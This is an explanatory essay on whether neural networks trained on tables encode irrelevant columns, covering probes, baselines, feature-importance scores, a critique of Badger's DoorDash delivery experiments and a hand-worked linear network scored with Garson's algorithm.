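# Whether neural networks trained on tables encode columns their task does not need, and what that means for feature importance

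## What it means for a hidden layer to encode a column, and for a column to be important

Tabular data have one row for each record, such as an order, patient or loan, and one column for each measured variable. A common machine learning task is to predict one variable, the target, from the others. A neural network trained to do this computes lists of intermediate numbers before it produces a prediction, and those lists often carry information about columns unrelated to the target. Finding information about a column in these lists is therefore only weak evidence that the prediction depends on that column.

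Take a delivery company's table. Each row is an order, and the columns are the distance in kilometres, the number of items, the order amount in euros and the last digit of the customer's account number. The target is the delivery time in minutes. Suppose the true rule is

$$\text{time} = 10 + 3 \cdot \text{distance} + 2 \cdot \text{items} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise (traffic, a broken lift) is independent of every column. The order amount and the account digit play no part in the rule.

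The standard neural network for such a table is the multilayer perceptron. With one hidden layer it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{y} = v^\top h + c.$$

Here $x$ is the row of column values, $W$ is a matrix of weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list $h$ is the hidden layer, and its entries are called activations. Deeper networks repeat the first step several times. Training starts from random values of $W$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ and adjusts them to reduce the error, which is the average squared gap between the prediction $\hat{y}$ and the recorded time. The hidden layer affects the error only through $\hat{y}$, so two hidden layers that lead to the same predictions have the same error, whatever else they contain.

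### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

People call a column "irrelevant" when it is absent from the true rule, statistically independent of the target, or ignored by the trained network. A column can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The order amount is absent from the rule but not independent of the delivery time, since orders with more items tend to cost more. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of this case, in which the target equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ predicts the target well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. The paper also gives an opposite example, in which the target is 1 when two fair coin flips differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function). Each flip is independent of the target, yet the two together determine it exactly.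 The account digit is both absent from the rule and independent of the target.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that if the target is a function of the columns plus independent noise, and no column is an exact function of the others, then a column is absent from that function exactly when it is independent of the target given all the other columns. The equivalence fails for a column that affects the target's spread but not its average. If rain made delivery times more erratic without lengthening them on average, it would be absent from the function for the expected time but still informative about delivery times.

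Whether a network ignores a column is a fact about the fitted model. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows in which two columns were near-copies of each other and independent of the target, then fitted a linear model with pairwise interactions to 70% of the rows. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. The two parts of this term nearly cancel on the simulated rows, so the model still explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, but its output responds to both columns. It is best to call a column "irrelevant" only if it is absent from the true rule, and to state separately whether it is also independent of the target.

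### Present, readable, used

A hidden layer contains information about a column if knowing the layer's activations narrows down the column's value at all. The usual measure, Shannon's mutual information, doesn't limit how much computation the decoding may take. By this measure, information about the input can only stay the same or decrease from one layer of a multilayer perceptron to the next, because each layer is computed only from the layer before it. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) sets out the corresponding inequalities.

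To say only that a hidden layer contains information about a column is a weak claim, because that information may be hard to extract. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that encrypting a text does not change the mutual information between the text and its label, but makes the label much harder to predict for anyone who cannot decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, which measures how much information functions from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, this equals Shannon mutual information. Their framework also covers the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, the share of variance that a fit explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation, so a hidden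 layer can make information about a column easier to extract, even though it cannot hold more of it than the table did.

A network uses the information in a layer if changing that information changes the output. A column can be readable from the layer even if the network doesn't use it. The network can also use a column that isn't readable. Suppose the hidden layer is a single number, the XOR of the two coin flips. Turning over the first coin always reverses the output, so the network uses that column, but you can't tell from the hidden number alone how the first coin landed.

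Both mismatches occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as patches called tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the tokens showing the objects, but overwriting those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, overwriting the object tokens flipped predictions even though a decoder recovered little about the count. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models on data where every sentence had the same tense, so tense could not help with the task. They could still recover tense from the models' representations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers one explanation for such findings, which is that a layer may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later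 computation never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or altering the information and checking whether the downstream computation changes as expected.

### Probes and their baselines

The tool for measuring readability is the probe, a small model trained on a frozen hidden layer; Belinkov reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). To probe the delivery network for the order amount, a researcher trains the network on delivery times and then fixes its weights. The researcher runs a set of orders through it and records, for each order $i$, the activations $h^{(i)}$ and the true amount $z^{(i)}$. A linear probe

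$$\hat{z} = w^\top h + a$$

is then fitted by least squares on some of the orders and scored on the rest:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z^{(i)} - \hat{z}^{(i)})^2}{\sum_i (z^{(i)} - \bar{z})^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average $\bar{z}$. For a column of categories, logistic regression and a classification score replace least squares and $R^2$. The score is calculated without the delivery network's own prediction, so it cannot show whether that prediction depends on the amount.

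A probe's score also means little without a baseline, partly because the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests for this by assigning each word a fixed random label, which the probe can get right only by memorising. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference of 26.0 points, called selectivity, is a better guide to what the layer encodes than the 97.2% accuracy. Belinkov notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones, which is one reason to prefer them. However, a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode a property. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

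A probe's result may also have nothing to do with training, because random weights mix the columns together without necessarily destroying the information in them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early study of an image classifier, found that probes could extract useful information from the first layers before any training. The untrained baseline therefore applies the same probe to a network of the same shape with random weights. The raw-input baseline fits the same kind of probe directly to the input columns, without the network.

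A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, show what happens when someone runs both. They probed a network that builds candidate drug molecules step by step, using its 256-number hidden representation of 32,054 molecules. Eleven chemical properties came out well. Molecular size, for instance, had an $R^2$ of 0.996, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so memorisation was not the reason. Then came the baselines. For drug-likeness, a standard composite score, the results were:

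| What the linear probe was given | $R^2$ for drug-likeness |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.586 |
| Untrained network of the same shape | 0.581 |
| Chemical descriptors, no network | 0.61 |

The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. Only the trained network produces good molecules, so training clearly changed something, but the probes could not detect it. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one random initialisation, though a different seed is unlikely to turn a gap of 0.005 into a large one.

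If the order amount is among the network's inputs, a linear probe on the raw columns recovers it perfectly by giving the amount a weight of 1 and every other column a weight of 0, so no hidden layer can beat the raw-input baseline. A high score from a hidden layer may then show only that the layer did not destroy the column. The useful comparison is with the untrained network, which shows whether training preserved the column better or worse than random mixing does. The raw-input baseline becomes informative when the network does not receive the probed column, because it then measures how well the remaining columns predict the missing one.

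### Learned, emergent and causal representations

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn these cautions into definitions. They write about "world models", internal representations of the situation behind a network's data, but their definitions also apply to columns. They split the network into two stages, $f_1$ from the input $X$ to a hidden layer $Z$, and $f_2$ from $Z$ to the output $Y$. The layer contains a model of some quantity $M$ if a function $g$ from a simple class fixed in advance, typically the linear functions, recovers $M$ from $Z$. When $M$ is a column, $g$ is a successful probe. They add further conditions because this one is too easy to meet.

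A representation is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers $M$ directly from $X$. Under linear probing, an input column or a weighted sum of columns always fails this test, because each is a linear function of $X$. The product of distance and items could pass, because no linear function of the two yields it. "Equally simple" is hard to judge because $X$ and $Z$ may differ greatly in size, so Li and colleagues also suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and checking whether a simple reader still succeeds, which is the same as the untrained baseline.

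$M$ is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output $Y$. This condition rules out quantities that the task forces the network to represent. If the network relied on distance alone and predicted $10 + 3 \cdot \text{distance}$, distance would not meet the condition, because subtracting 10 from the prediction and dividing by 3 recovers it. The account digit meets the condition because the predicted time contains no information about it. Any column that is independent of everything the network uses meets the condition automatically, so for such a column the result is not a sign of anything interesting.

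The *causal* condition links the representation to the output and can be met completely or partially. A representation is causally complete if $M$ alone determines $Y$, and partially causal if $M$ determines some aspect of $Y$ that varies from case to case. Li and colleagues cite a text-generating network in which researchers fixed the value of one neuron. Fixing it at zero made the text negative in sentiment and fixing it at one made the text positive, although the neuron did not determine which character came next. In the delivery network, distance would be partially causal if it almost entirely determined whether the predicted time exceeded an hour. This condition is stricter than "used" in the ordinary sense, because a column might shift every prediction by a few seconds without determining any aspect of it.

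An input column that the output ignores fails both versions, however well a probe can read it. Li and colleagues describe this case using a hidden layer with two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, where $Z_1$ holds the information and $f_2$ reads only $Z_2$. If the account digit survives in the hidden layer, for example, it is readable and emergent but neither learned nor causal.

### Importance scores

Importance scores, also called attributions, measure how much a column contributes to a model's output or accuracy. The common ones don't probe the hidden layer, so a column can be perfectly readable there and still score zero. Local scores explain one prediction, and global scores describe the model over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods all simulate removing a column. The methods differ in how they remove it, which model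 behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the result as one number.

**Occlusion** replaces one value with a baseline $b_j$ and records the change in a single prediction:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j = b_j).$$

Attribution measures how different a prediction would be if the column held its baseline value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use zero as the baseline. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) allows any value. The choice matters for a table because zero kilometres or zero euros may describe an order that could never exist.

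**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope of the output by the column's value:

$$x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Gradient times input estimates how much of the prediction the column would account for if the network were linear, with the slope it has at this row. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts future capital as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ from two investments. Judging by the slopes, 1.05 and 10, the next euro should go into the second investment. But with 100,000 euros already in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the total and the second only 10,000. On a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient times input and occlusion agree. They can differ on a nonlinear one. For example, a network that computes $\max(0, 10 - \text{distance})$ has slope zero at 12 kilometres, so gradient times input gives 0, while occlusion to zero gives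 −10.

**Permutation importance** is global. It shuffles a column across rows, so that each row receives some other row's value $\tilde{X}_j$, and measures how much the average error $L$ grows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\right],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other columns. The score tells how much accuracy this particular model loses when the column no longer matches the rest of the row. That is reliance under one kind of intervention, and *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, warns against equating it with statistical dependence. The near-copies in Ewald and colleagues' simulation show why. Shuffling one of them breaks the cancellation in $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, the error rises, and a column fully independent of the target receives a positive score.

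**The Shapley value** comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to a single prediction, with the columns as players:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right].$$

$F$ is the set of all columns, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the columns in $S$ are known. The score for column $j$ is the change in the expected prediction when $j$ is added to the known columns, averaged over every order in which the columns can be added one at a time. The scores sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

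Suppose the delivery network has learned the true rule exactly and receives an order of 2 items to an address 5 kilometres away. The average order has 3 items and travels 4 kilometres, with standard deviations of 1 item and 2 kilometres. The network predicts 29 minutes, compared with an average of 28.

| Column | Occlusion to zero (min) | Gradient × input (min) | Shapley, columns treated as independent (min) | Permutation, squared error (min²) |
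|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 15 | 15 | 3 | 72 |
| Items | 4 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Order amount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of items adds 4 minutes compared with an empty order and subtracts 2 compared with an average one, and both figures are correct. For a linear model with independent columns, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as the weight times the difference between the column's value and its mean, here $2 \times (2 - 3) = -2$ minutes.

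The zero for the order amount depends on how $v(S)$ fills in the unknown columns. Lundberg and Lee define it by the conditional expectation, which accounts for correlations, and treat independence as a simplifying approximation. Suppose the expected item count, given only the amount on this order, is 2.5. Adding the amount before the item count then lowers the expected prediction by 1 minute, while adding it afterwards changes nothing. The amount therefore gets the average, −0.5 minutes, even though the network never reads that column. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found the same effect in the global version of the score, which divides up accuracy instead of a single prediction. When two columns had a correlation of 0.6 and the target depended on only one of them, the other still received a nonzero share. They propose as a minimum requirement that a column score zero exactly when it is independent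 of the target given the other columns. The conditional Shapley value does not meet this requirement because, by their account, it gives a column zero only when that column is independent of the target and of every other column.

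## A network trained on one column of a delivery table

In *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, Badger (2022) trained a small network on real delivery orders to output ten times the value of one column, then found signs of two other columns in its hidden layers. Badger concluded that networks form useful embeddings of columns their task does not need. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, mainly because the three columns rise and fall together.

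Four sample orders on a companion web page, *Structured Sequence Inputs*, match the first rows of a dataset of 197,428 DoorDash orders from early 2015. *Food Delivery Duration Prediction* (Guo, 2021) analyses the same dataset. Badger numbers the columns from 0 and replaces the real delivery time with three artificial targets, called controls.

| Column | Contents | First order | Controls that use it |
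|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Store number | 1845 | none |
| 1 | Market | 1 | none |
| 2 | Time of order | 2015-02-06 22:24:17 | 3 |
| 3 | Cost | 3441 | 2 |
| 4 | Couriers on shift | 33 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Busy couriers | 14 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | Outstanding orders | 21 | none |
| 7 | Estimated transit time | 861 | 3 |
| 8 | Delivery time estimated by a linear regression | 3218 | none |

### From a row to a string of characters

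Networks for tables usually receive one number for each numeric column. Badger instead wrote each row as a string of characters, to see whether a network could work without the usual cleaning and scaling. Every column gets a fixed number of characters. A placeholder fills out short values, so 33 in a four-character column becomes `33__`, and long values lose their last characters. Each character is then one-hot encoded as 15 numbers, one for each possible symbol, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 everywhere else. In one version of the code, a row has 44 characters, or 660 numbers, and column 4 takes up 60 of them.

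The fixed widths keep the columns apart. If the encoding skipped a missing market number, every later character would move one place to the left, and a digit's position would no longer identify its column. Badger found that fixed widths gave a lower test error than variable ones. But a fixed width that is too small loses information. With four characters for the cost, 13400 and 1340 are encoded identically, so Badger widened that column to five.

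This encoding changes what it means to find a column in a hidden layer, because a linear probe can no longer read the column's value from the raw input. A 3 at the start of a field stands for 3 if no other digit follows, 30 if one does and 300 if two do, so no weighted sum of the 60 numbers gives the right value for every order. The network has to learn to decode column 4 before it can multiply it by ten. If a linear probe could recover the number from a hidden layer, that layer would therefore meet Li and colleagues' condition for a learned representation, at least if the probe on the raw input must also be linear.

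The network is a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 500, 100 and 20 units, each followed by ReLU, and a single output. The code in *Structured Sequence Inputs* takes the first 10,000 orders, shuffles them and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing. Training minimises the average absolute error.

The three control targets are

$$y_1 = 10a_4, \qquad y_2 = \frac{a_3}{100}\,a_5, \qquad y_3 = \frac{\sin(a_2)\,a_5}{a_4 + 0.01} + \frac{a_7}{10},$$

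where $a_j$ is the order's value in column $j$. These formulas contain no noise, and they settle in advance which columns are irrelevant. For Control 1, the simplest, that is every column except column 4. The first order has 33 couriers on shift, so its target is 330. The perceptron learned to predict Control 1 almost perfectly on test orders, and on Control 2 it reached an $R^2$ above 0.997.

### Comparing distances between orders

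Badger did not train a probe on the hidden layers. The test compares distances between pairs of orders instead:

1. Run a set of test orders through the trained network and record the activations of one hidden layer.
2. For each pair of orders, add up the absolute differences between their activations. This is the L1 distance,
$$m_{1,2} = \sum_i \left|h_i^{(1)} - h_i^{(2)}\right|.$$
3. For the same pair, take the absolute difference between their values in the column of interest.
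4. Plot the first distance against the second, with one point for each pair.

One of Badger's examples has 200 orders, which give 19,900 points, one for each pair of orders. If orders with similar values lie close together in the hidden layer and orders with different values lie far apart, the points slope upwards, and Badger counts the column as embedded.

Most hidden layers of the Control 1 network pass this test for column 4, the number of couriers on shift. This is almost inevitable, because the prediction depends on the input only through the hidden layers, and dividing an accurate prediction by ten gives the number of couriers on shift. More interestingly, the network also passes for column 5, the number of busy couriers, and column 6, the number of outstanding orders, neither of which appears in the formula.

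A simple alternative explanation is that the hidden layer holds only column 4. When many couriers are on shift, many are usually busy and many orders are open, so even a layer consisting of a single number equal to column 4 could pass the test for all three columns. The four sample orders show this pattern, with 33, 1, 1 and 1 couriers on shift; 14, 2, 0 and 1 busy couriers; and 21, 2, 0 and 2 outstanding orders.

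| Pair of orders | Distance in the hidden layer | Difference in busy couriers | Difference in outstanding orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32 | 12 | 19 |
| 1 and 3 | 32 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 and 4 | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Distances in the hidden layer correlate at 0.99 with differences in busy couriers and also with differences in outstanding orders, but the layer does not encode either column separately. The first order, with 33 couriers, accounts for most of the correlation in this small sample, but the same effect will appear in a larger table if the columns are strongly related.

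*Delivery Time Prediction*, which analyzes a version of the same data with 175,777 orders, describes the three columns as highly correlated and reports variance inflation factors of 13.1, 12.7 and 11.1. The factor equals $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a column's variance that a linear regression on the other columns explains, so that share is 91% to 92% for each of the three. These figures come from the larger table, not Badger's 10,000 orders, but it would be surprising if the correlation disappeared in the smaller set.

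On a second companion page, *Interpretable Deep Learning*, Badger calls column 4 "closely related" to the two columns after it and uses that relationship to explain their importance scores. The paper does not apply the same reasoning to the distance plots.

A more convincing test would compare only pairs of orders with the same number of couriers on shift. If their activations still moved apart as their numbers of busy couriers diverged, the layer would contain information about column 5 that it could not have obtained from column 4. Another option is to test column 7, the estimated transit time. Its variance inflation factor is only 1.005, so it has almost no linear relationship with the other columns, and a clear slope would be hard to attribute to them.

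### How much the plots can show

One of Badger's remarks supports the simpler explanation. Because the points lie close to a straight line, Badger infers that the network maps most inputs to something near a one-dimensional curve. On a surface with two or more dimensions, many activations would lie at the same distance from a given activation but lead to different outputs, so the points would scatter more widely around the line.

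If the plot for column 4 were a perfect line through the origin, two orders with the same number of couriers on shift would have a distance of zero, and therefore identical activations. The layer would then contain no information about busy couriers (column 5) beyond what column 4 already provides. The real points scatter around the line, and that scatter could contain separate information about column 5. The distance test is poorly suited to finding it because the test adds up all the differences between two sets of activations, whatever their cause.

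Badger also discusses the plots without giving correlation coefficients. With them, a reader could check whether the network does better on column 5 than that column's correlation with column 4 would predict.

*Structured Sequence Inputs* includes an informal untrained baseline, but only for a different quantity, the Control 2 target $(a_3/100)\,a_5$. Badger plotted distances in the hidden layer against differences in this target and found no correlation before training and a visible one afterwards. Neither the paper nor the companion page describes the same comparison for columns 5 and 6 in the Control 1 network.

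That comparison would probably have come out the same way and left the question open. In the raw encoding, the distance between two orders is twice the number of characters that differ, so 33 is as far from 34 as it is from 39. Random weights have no tendency to put these numbers in order. Training for Control 1 spreads the orders out by column 4, and so also by the columns correlated with it. An untrained baseline could therefore confirm that training produced the slope for column 5 without showing that the network had kept column 5 separately. A probe might give the opposite result on the untrained network, since 500 random units could preserve the digits of column 5 well enough for the probe to recover them, while the distances remained unrelated to the column's value.

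The test can also miss information. Badger fed the same characters to a transformer, which uses attention layers to combine information from different positions in a sequence. A stack of these layers, the encoder, passed its result to a small fully connected layer that made the prediction. Plots of the end of the encoder looked poorly organised for Control 1 and showed little sign of any embedding for Control 3. But when Badger trained a model without the encoder, accuracy fell severely. Badger therefore warns that a missing correlation does not rule out an embedding.

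One likely reason is that L1 distance weights every activation equally, whereas the next layer can give more weight to the few that matter. If one activation out of 100 held column 4 and the other 99 varied for unrelated reasons, a linear probe could recover the column exactly even though the plot showed almost nothing. The comparison with the smaller model shows only that having an encoder helps, not what the output uses, because Badger trained a new model instead of changing the activations of the existing one.

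### The combined importance score

Badger also measured which columns the output responds to, using a score that combines occlusion with gradient times input. For occlusion, Badger moved a two-character window along the input one character at a time, set the numbers for the characters inside it to zero, and recorded the absolute change in the prediction. Zero differs from the placeholder for an empty field, so blanking out a value does not give the network the same input as leaving the field empty.

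For gradient times input, Badger uses the absolute value of the slope. Only one of the 15 numbers for each character is 1, so the score is the size of the slope for the character that is there.

To combine the two methods, which can disagree, Badger divides each set of scores by its largest value, averages the two sets and gives each column the highest average among its characters:

$$v'_i = \max_j \frac{v^{\text{occ}}_{ij} + v^{\text{grad}}_{ij}}{2}.$$

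Here $i$ is the column and $j$ is a character's position within it. Badger then averages the column scores over 100 orders. On Control 1, column 4 scores highest, as it should. On Control 2, the cost and the number of busy couriers score highest, and these are the two columns in that formula. Before training, according to *Interpretable Deep Learning*, occlusion scores are spread more or less at random across the characters.

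So the score identifies the right column when the answer is known, but it is less useful for showing that a column has no effect. It averages absolute values over many orders, so small accidental responses cannot cancel out and always produce a positive score. Dividing by the largest value also hides how many units the prediction moved.

The columns near column 4 also score fairly high on Control 1. Badger attributes this to their correlation with column 4, but correlation in the data alone cannot produce an occlusion score. If the network ignored column 5, blanking out only that column would leave the prediction unchanged, however closely it correlated with column 4. The network may rely partly on busy couriers as a stand-in for couriers on shift.

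The sliding window is another possible explanation. When it covers the last character of column 4 and the first character of column 5, the code assigns the full change in the prediction to each character. A column's score is the maximum over its characters, so this one window could raise column 5's score even if the network never used column 5. The same could happen to column 3, on the other side of column 4. Blanking out one whole column at a time would avoid the problem.

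### From importance to encoding, and back

Badger argues that a column with a high score is likely to be embedded in the hidden layers. This reasoning is sound for a network without skip connections, which are links that carry information around a layer. If changing a column changes the output of such a network, it must also change the activations of every layer in between, because the column can affect the output only through those layers. With a skip connection, the output could still depend on a column that one layer doesn't encode.

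This does not guarantee that anyone can recover the column from the layer, as the two coin flips showed. Recovery is guaranteed in the special case of Control 1, because the output itself determines column 4.

A low importance score is not evidence that a column is missing from the hidden layers, because the output may ignore a column that those layers still encode. Badger usually describes the score as a rough guide to which columns the network embeds, which is reasonable, but it also says that attribution shows which inputs the network will *not* embed. That claim is too strong, and relying on it would be risky for anyone checking that a network had discarded a sensitive column.

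To explain why a network would keep columns it does not need, Badger suggests that when many inputs could affect the output, a hidden layer is likely to hold broader information because the model "cannot be sure" which of them matter. This explanation is loose, since irrelevant inputs can survive training just because nothing in the training error removes them. It also fits the main example, Control 1, badly. Control 1 depends on one column and contains no noise, so it should leave the least uncertainty about which inputs matter. The suggestion does predict that a network trained on a target with many relevant columns should retain more about an irrelevant one. Badger could have tested this by comparing Control 1 with Control 3 on column 6, which neither formula uses, but did not report doing so.

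### What other networks retain

Badger's experiments on other kinds of data do not suggest that networks generally keep any information that might turn out to matter. Badger (2022) studied image classifiers, mainly ResNet50, in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*. Starting from random pixels, Badger adjusted an image until a chosen layer responded to it almost as it did to a photograph of a dalmatian. The more closely the new image resembled the photograph, the more detail the layer had kept.

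In an untrained ResNet50, the reconstructions became worse with depth. Training made them clearer in the early layers but not in the late ones, where the reconstructed dog had different spots. Badger attributes the lost information partly to layers that have fewer numbers than the layer before and so cannot distinguish every possible input, and partly to ReLU, which turns all negative values into zero. If ReLU zeroes half the units, each layer needs to be twice as wide as the one before it to preserve everything.

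The delivery perceptron narrows from several hundred inputs to 20 units, so it cannot preserve every possible string of characters either. But real orders are a tiny fraction of those strings, and 20 units could still be enough to encode the number of busy couriers.

Language models lose much more of their input. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) found that transformers represent their input poorly and argued that attention discards most of it. This may partly explain why the encoder in the delivery experiment looked so disorganised. The paper's masked mixers, which replace attention with a fixed pattern of learned weights, kept more of the input.

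To measure the loss, Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze each network, including an untrained baseline, and gave it passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Badger then trained a second network to reconstruct the whole passage from the frozen network's activations at the passage's last token. The table shows the share of tokens that the second network got right.

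| Frozen network | Masked mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Trained to predict the next token | 5.48% | 5.01% |
| Trained to reproduce its input | 76.96% | 33.5% |

The reader recovered barely more tokens from a network trained to predict the next token than from one with random weights. Much larger models did little better. From a Llama 3.1 model with about a billion parameters, the reader recovered 5.30% of the tokens, and 34.8% when the passage was only 16 tokens long. Badger argues that a network which turns many tokens into one prediction computes a many-to-one function, and that training it to do so does not guarantee how much of the input any layer will store.

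These results fit poorly with the idea that networks keep information because it might matter. Almost any earlier word might affect a later one, so by that reasoning a language model should retain much of the passage. The comparison is not exact, because a language model can attend to earlier tokens and does not have to store them all in the last one. Reconstructing 512 tokens is also much harder than recovering one number from a delivery order. But the many-to-one argument also applies to Control 1, since orders with the same number of couriers on shift have the same target, whatever their other columns contain.

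## Why an irrelevant input survives training: a network worked by hand

Training removes an irrelevant column from a hidden layer only to the extent that the column disturbs the output. A network with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to show this exactly, and to show why a trained network's weights can be a poor guide to the columns it uses.

The network is linear, with no ReLU and no constant terms:

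$$h = Wx, \qquad f(x) = v^\top h.$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is $y = x_1$. So $x_2$ is absent from the rule and independent of the target. $W$ has two columns of three weights each, $w_1$ for $x_1$ and $w_2$ for $x_2$. We train only $W$ and keep $v$ fixed to shorten the algebra.

### What training can and cannot change

Write $a_j = v \cdot w_j$ for the total effect of input $j$ on the output, so that $f(x) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$. Half the average squared error is then

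$$L = \tfrac12 (a_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 a_2^2,$$

and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (a_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = a_2\,v.$$

Both gradients are multiples of $v$. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient at each step, so it moves each column of $W$ along $v$ and never changes the part at right angles to $v$. That part has no effect on the output, and therefore none on the error.

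With $v = (1, 1, 0)$ and a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the output and the target.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.8, −0.3) | $0.3x_1 + 1.3x_2$ |
| After 1 step | (0.27, 0.17, 0.4) | (0.37, 0.67, −0.3) | $0.44x_1 + 1.04x_2$ |
| After 10 steps | (0.51, 0.41, 0.4) | (−0.08, 0.22, −0.3) | $0.92x_1 + 0.14x_2$ |
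| End | (0.55, 0.45, 0.4) | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.3) | $x_1$ |

The trained network predicts the target perfectly. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.55x_1 - 0.15x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.45x_1 + 0.15x_2, \quad h_3 = 0.4x_1 - 0.3x_2,$$

and the output is $h_1 + h_2$, in which the two $x_2$ terms cancel. A linear probe can still recover the irrelevant input exactly:

$$x_2 = \frac{0.55h_2 - 0.45h_1}{0.15}.$$

For a row with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, the first two units have values 0.5 and 1.5. Their sum is 2, the correct prediction, and the probe's formula gives 4, the value of $x_2$.

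$x_2$ was already readable before training. It equaled $(2h_2 - h_1)/1.1$, so the untrained baseline also has an $R^2$ of 1. In Li and colleagues' terms, $x_2$ is emergent but neither learned nor causal.

Training did shrink the trace of $x_2$, reducing the squared length of $w_2$ from 0.98 to 0.135, a drop of 86%. The drop is unusually large because the starting column happened to point mostly along $v$. With $m$ hidden units and random starting weights, on average only $1/m$ of a column's squared length lies along $v$. In a layer of 500 units, training of this kind would remove about 0.2% of an irrelevant column's squared length.

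### Importance read from the weights

Before gradient-based scores became common, researchers often judged a column's importance by multiplying the weights along each path from the column to the output. The best-known method of this kind is Garson's algorithm, from 1991. Kingston, Maier and Lambert describe its steps in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. For each hidden unit, the algorithm multiplies each input weight by the unit's output weight, takes the absolute values of the products and converts them into shares that add up to 1. It then sums each input's shares over the hidden units and rescales the totals.

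In the worked network, the absolute products for $x_2$ add up to $0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30$, against $0.55 + 0.45 = 1.0$ for $x_1$. Garson's method gives $x_2$ a share of 21% in the first unit and 25% in the second, so its final importance is 23%, even though the network's output does not depend on $x_2$.

The third hidden unit has an output weight of zero, and published versions of the formula treat it differently. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* multiplies each unit's shares by its output weight, so the third unit contributes nothing. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* simplifies the formula so that the output weights cancel. The third unit then counts as much as each of the other two, and the importance of $x_2$ rises to 30%.

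| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute products | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Garson, shares weighted by output weight | 77% | 23% |
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 70% | 30% |
| Sum of signed products | 1.0 | 0 |

These scores for $x_2$ depend on the random starting weights. If $w_2$ had started at $(3, -3, -0.3)$, $x_2$ would have had no effect on the output from the beginning, and training would not have changed $w_2$. Garson's algorithm would then have given the unused input an importance of 86%. R Documentation's *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, the manual page for a software package that computes the score, explains that the weights suppress inputs unrelated to the target. In the worked network, though, only the sum of the weights goes to zero, and the individual weights do not have to.

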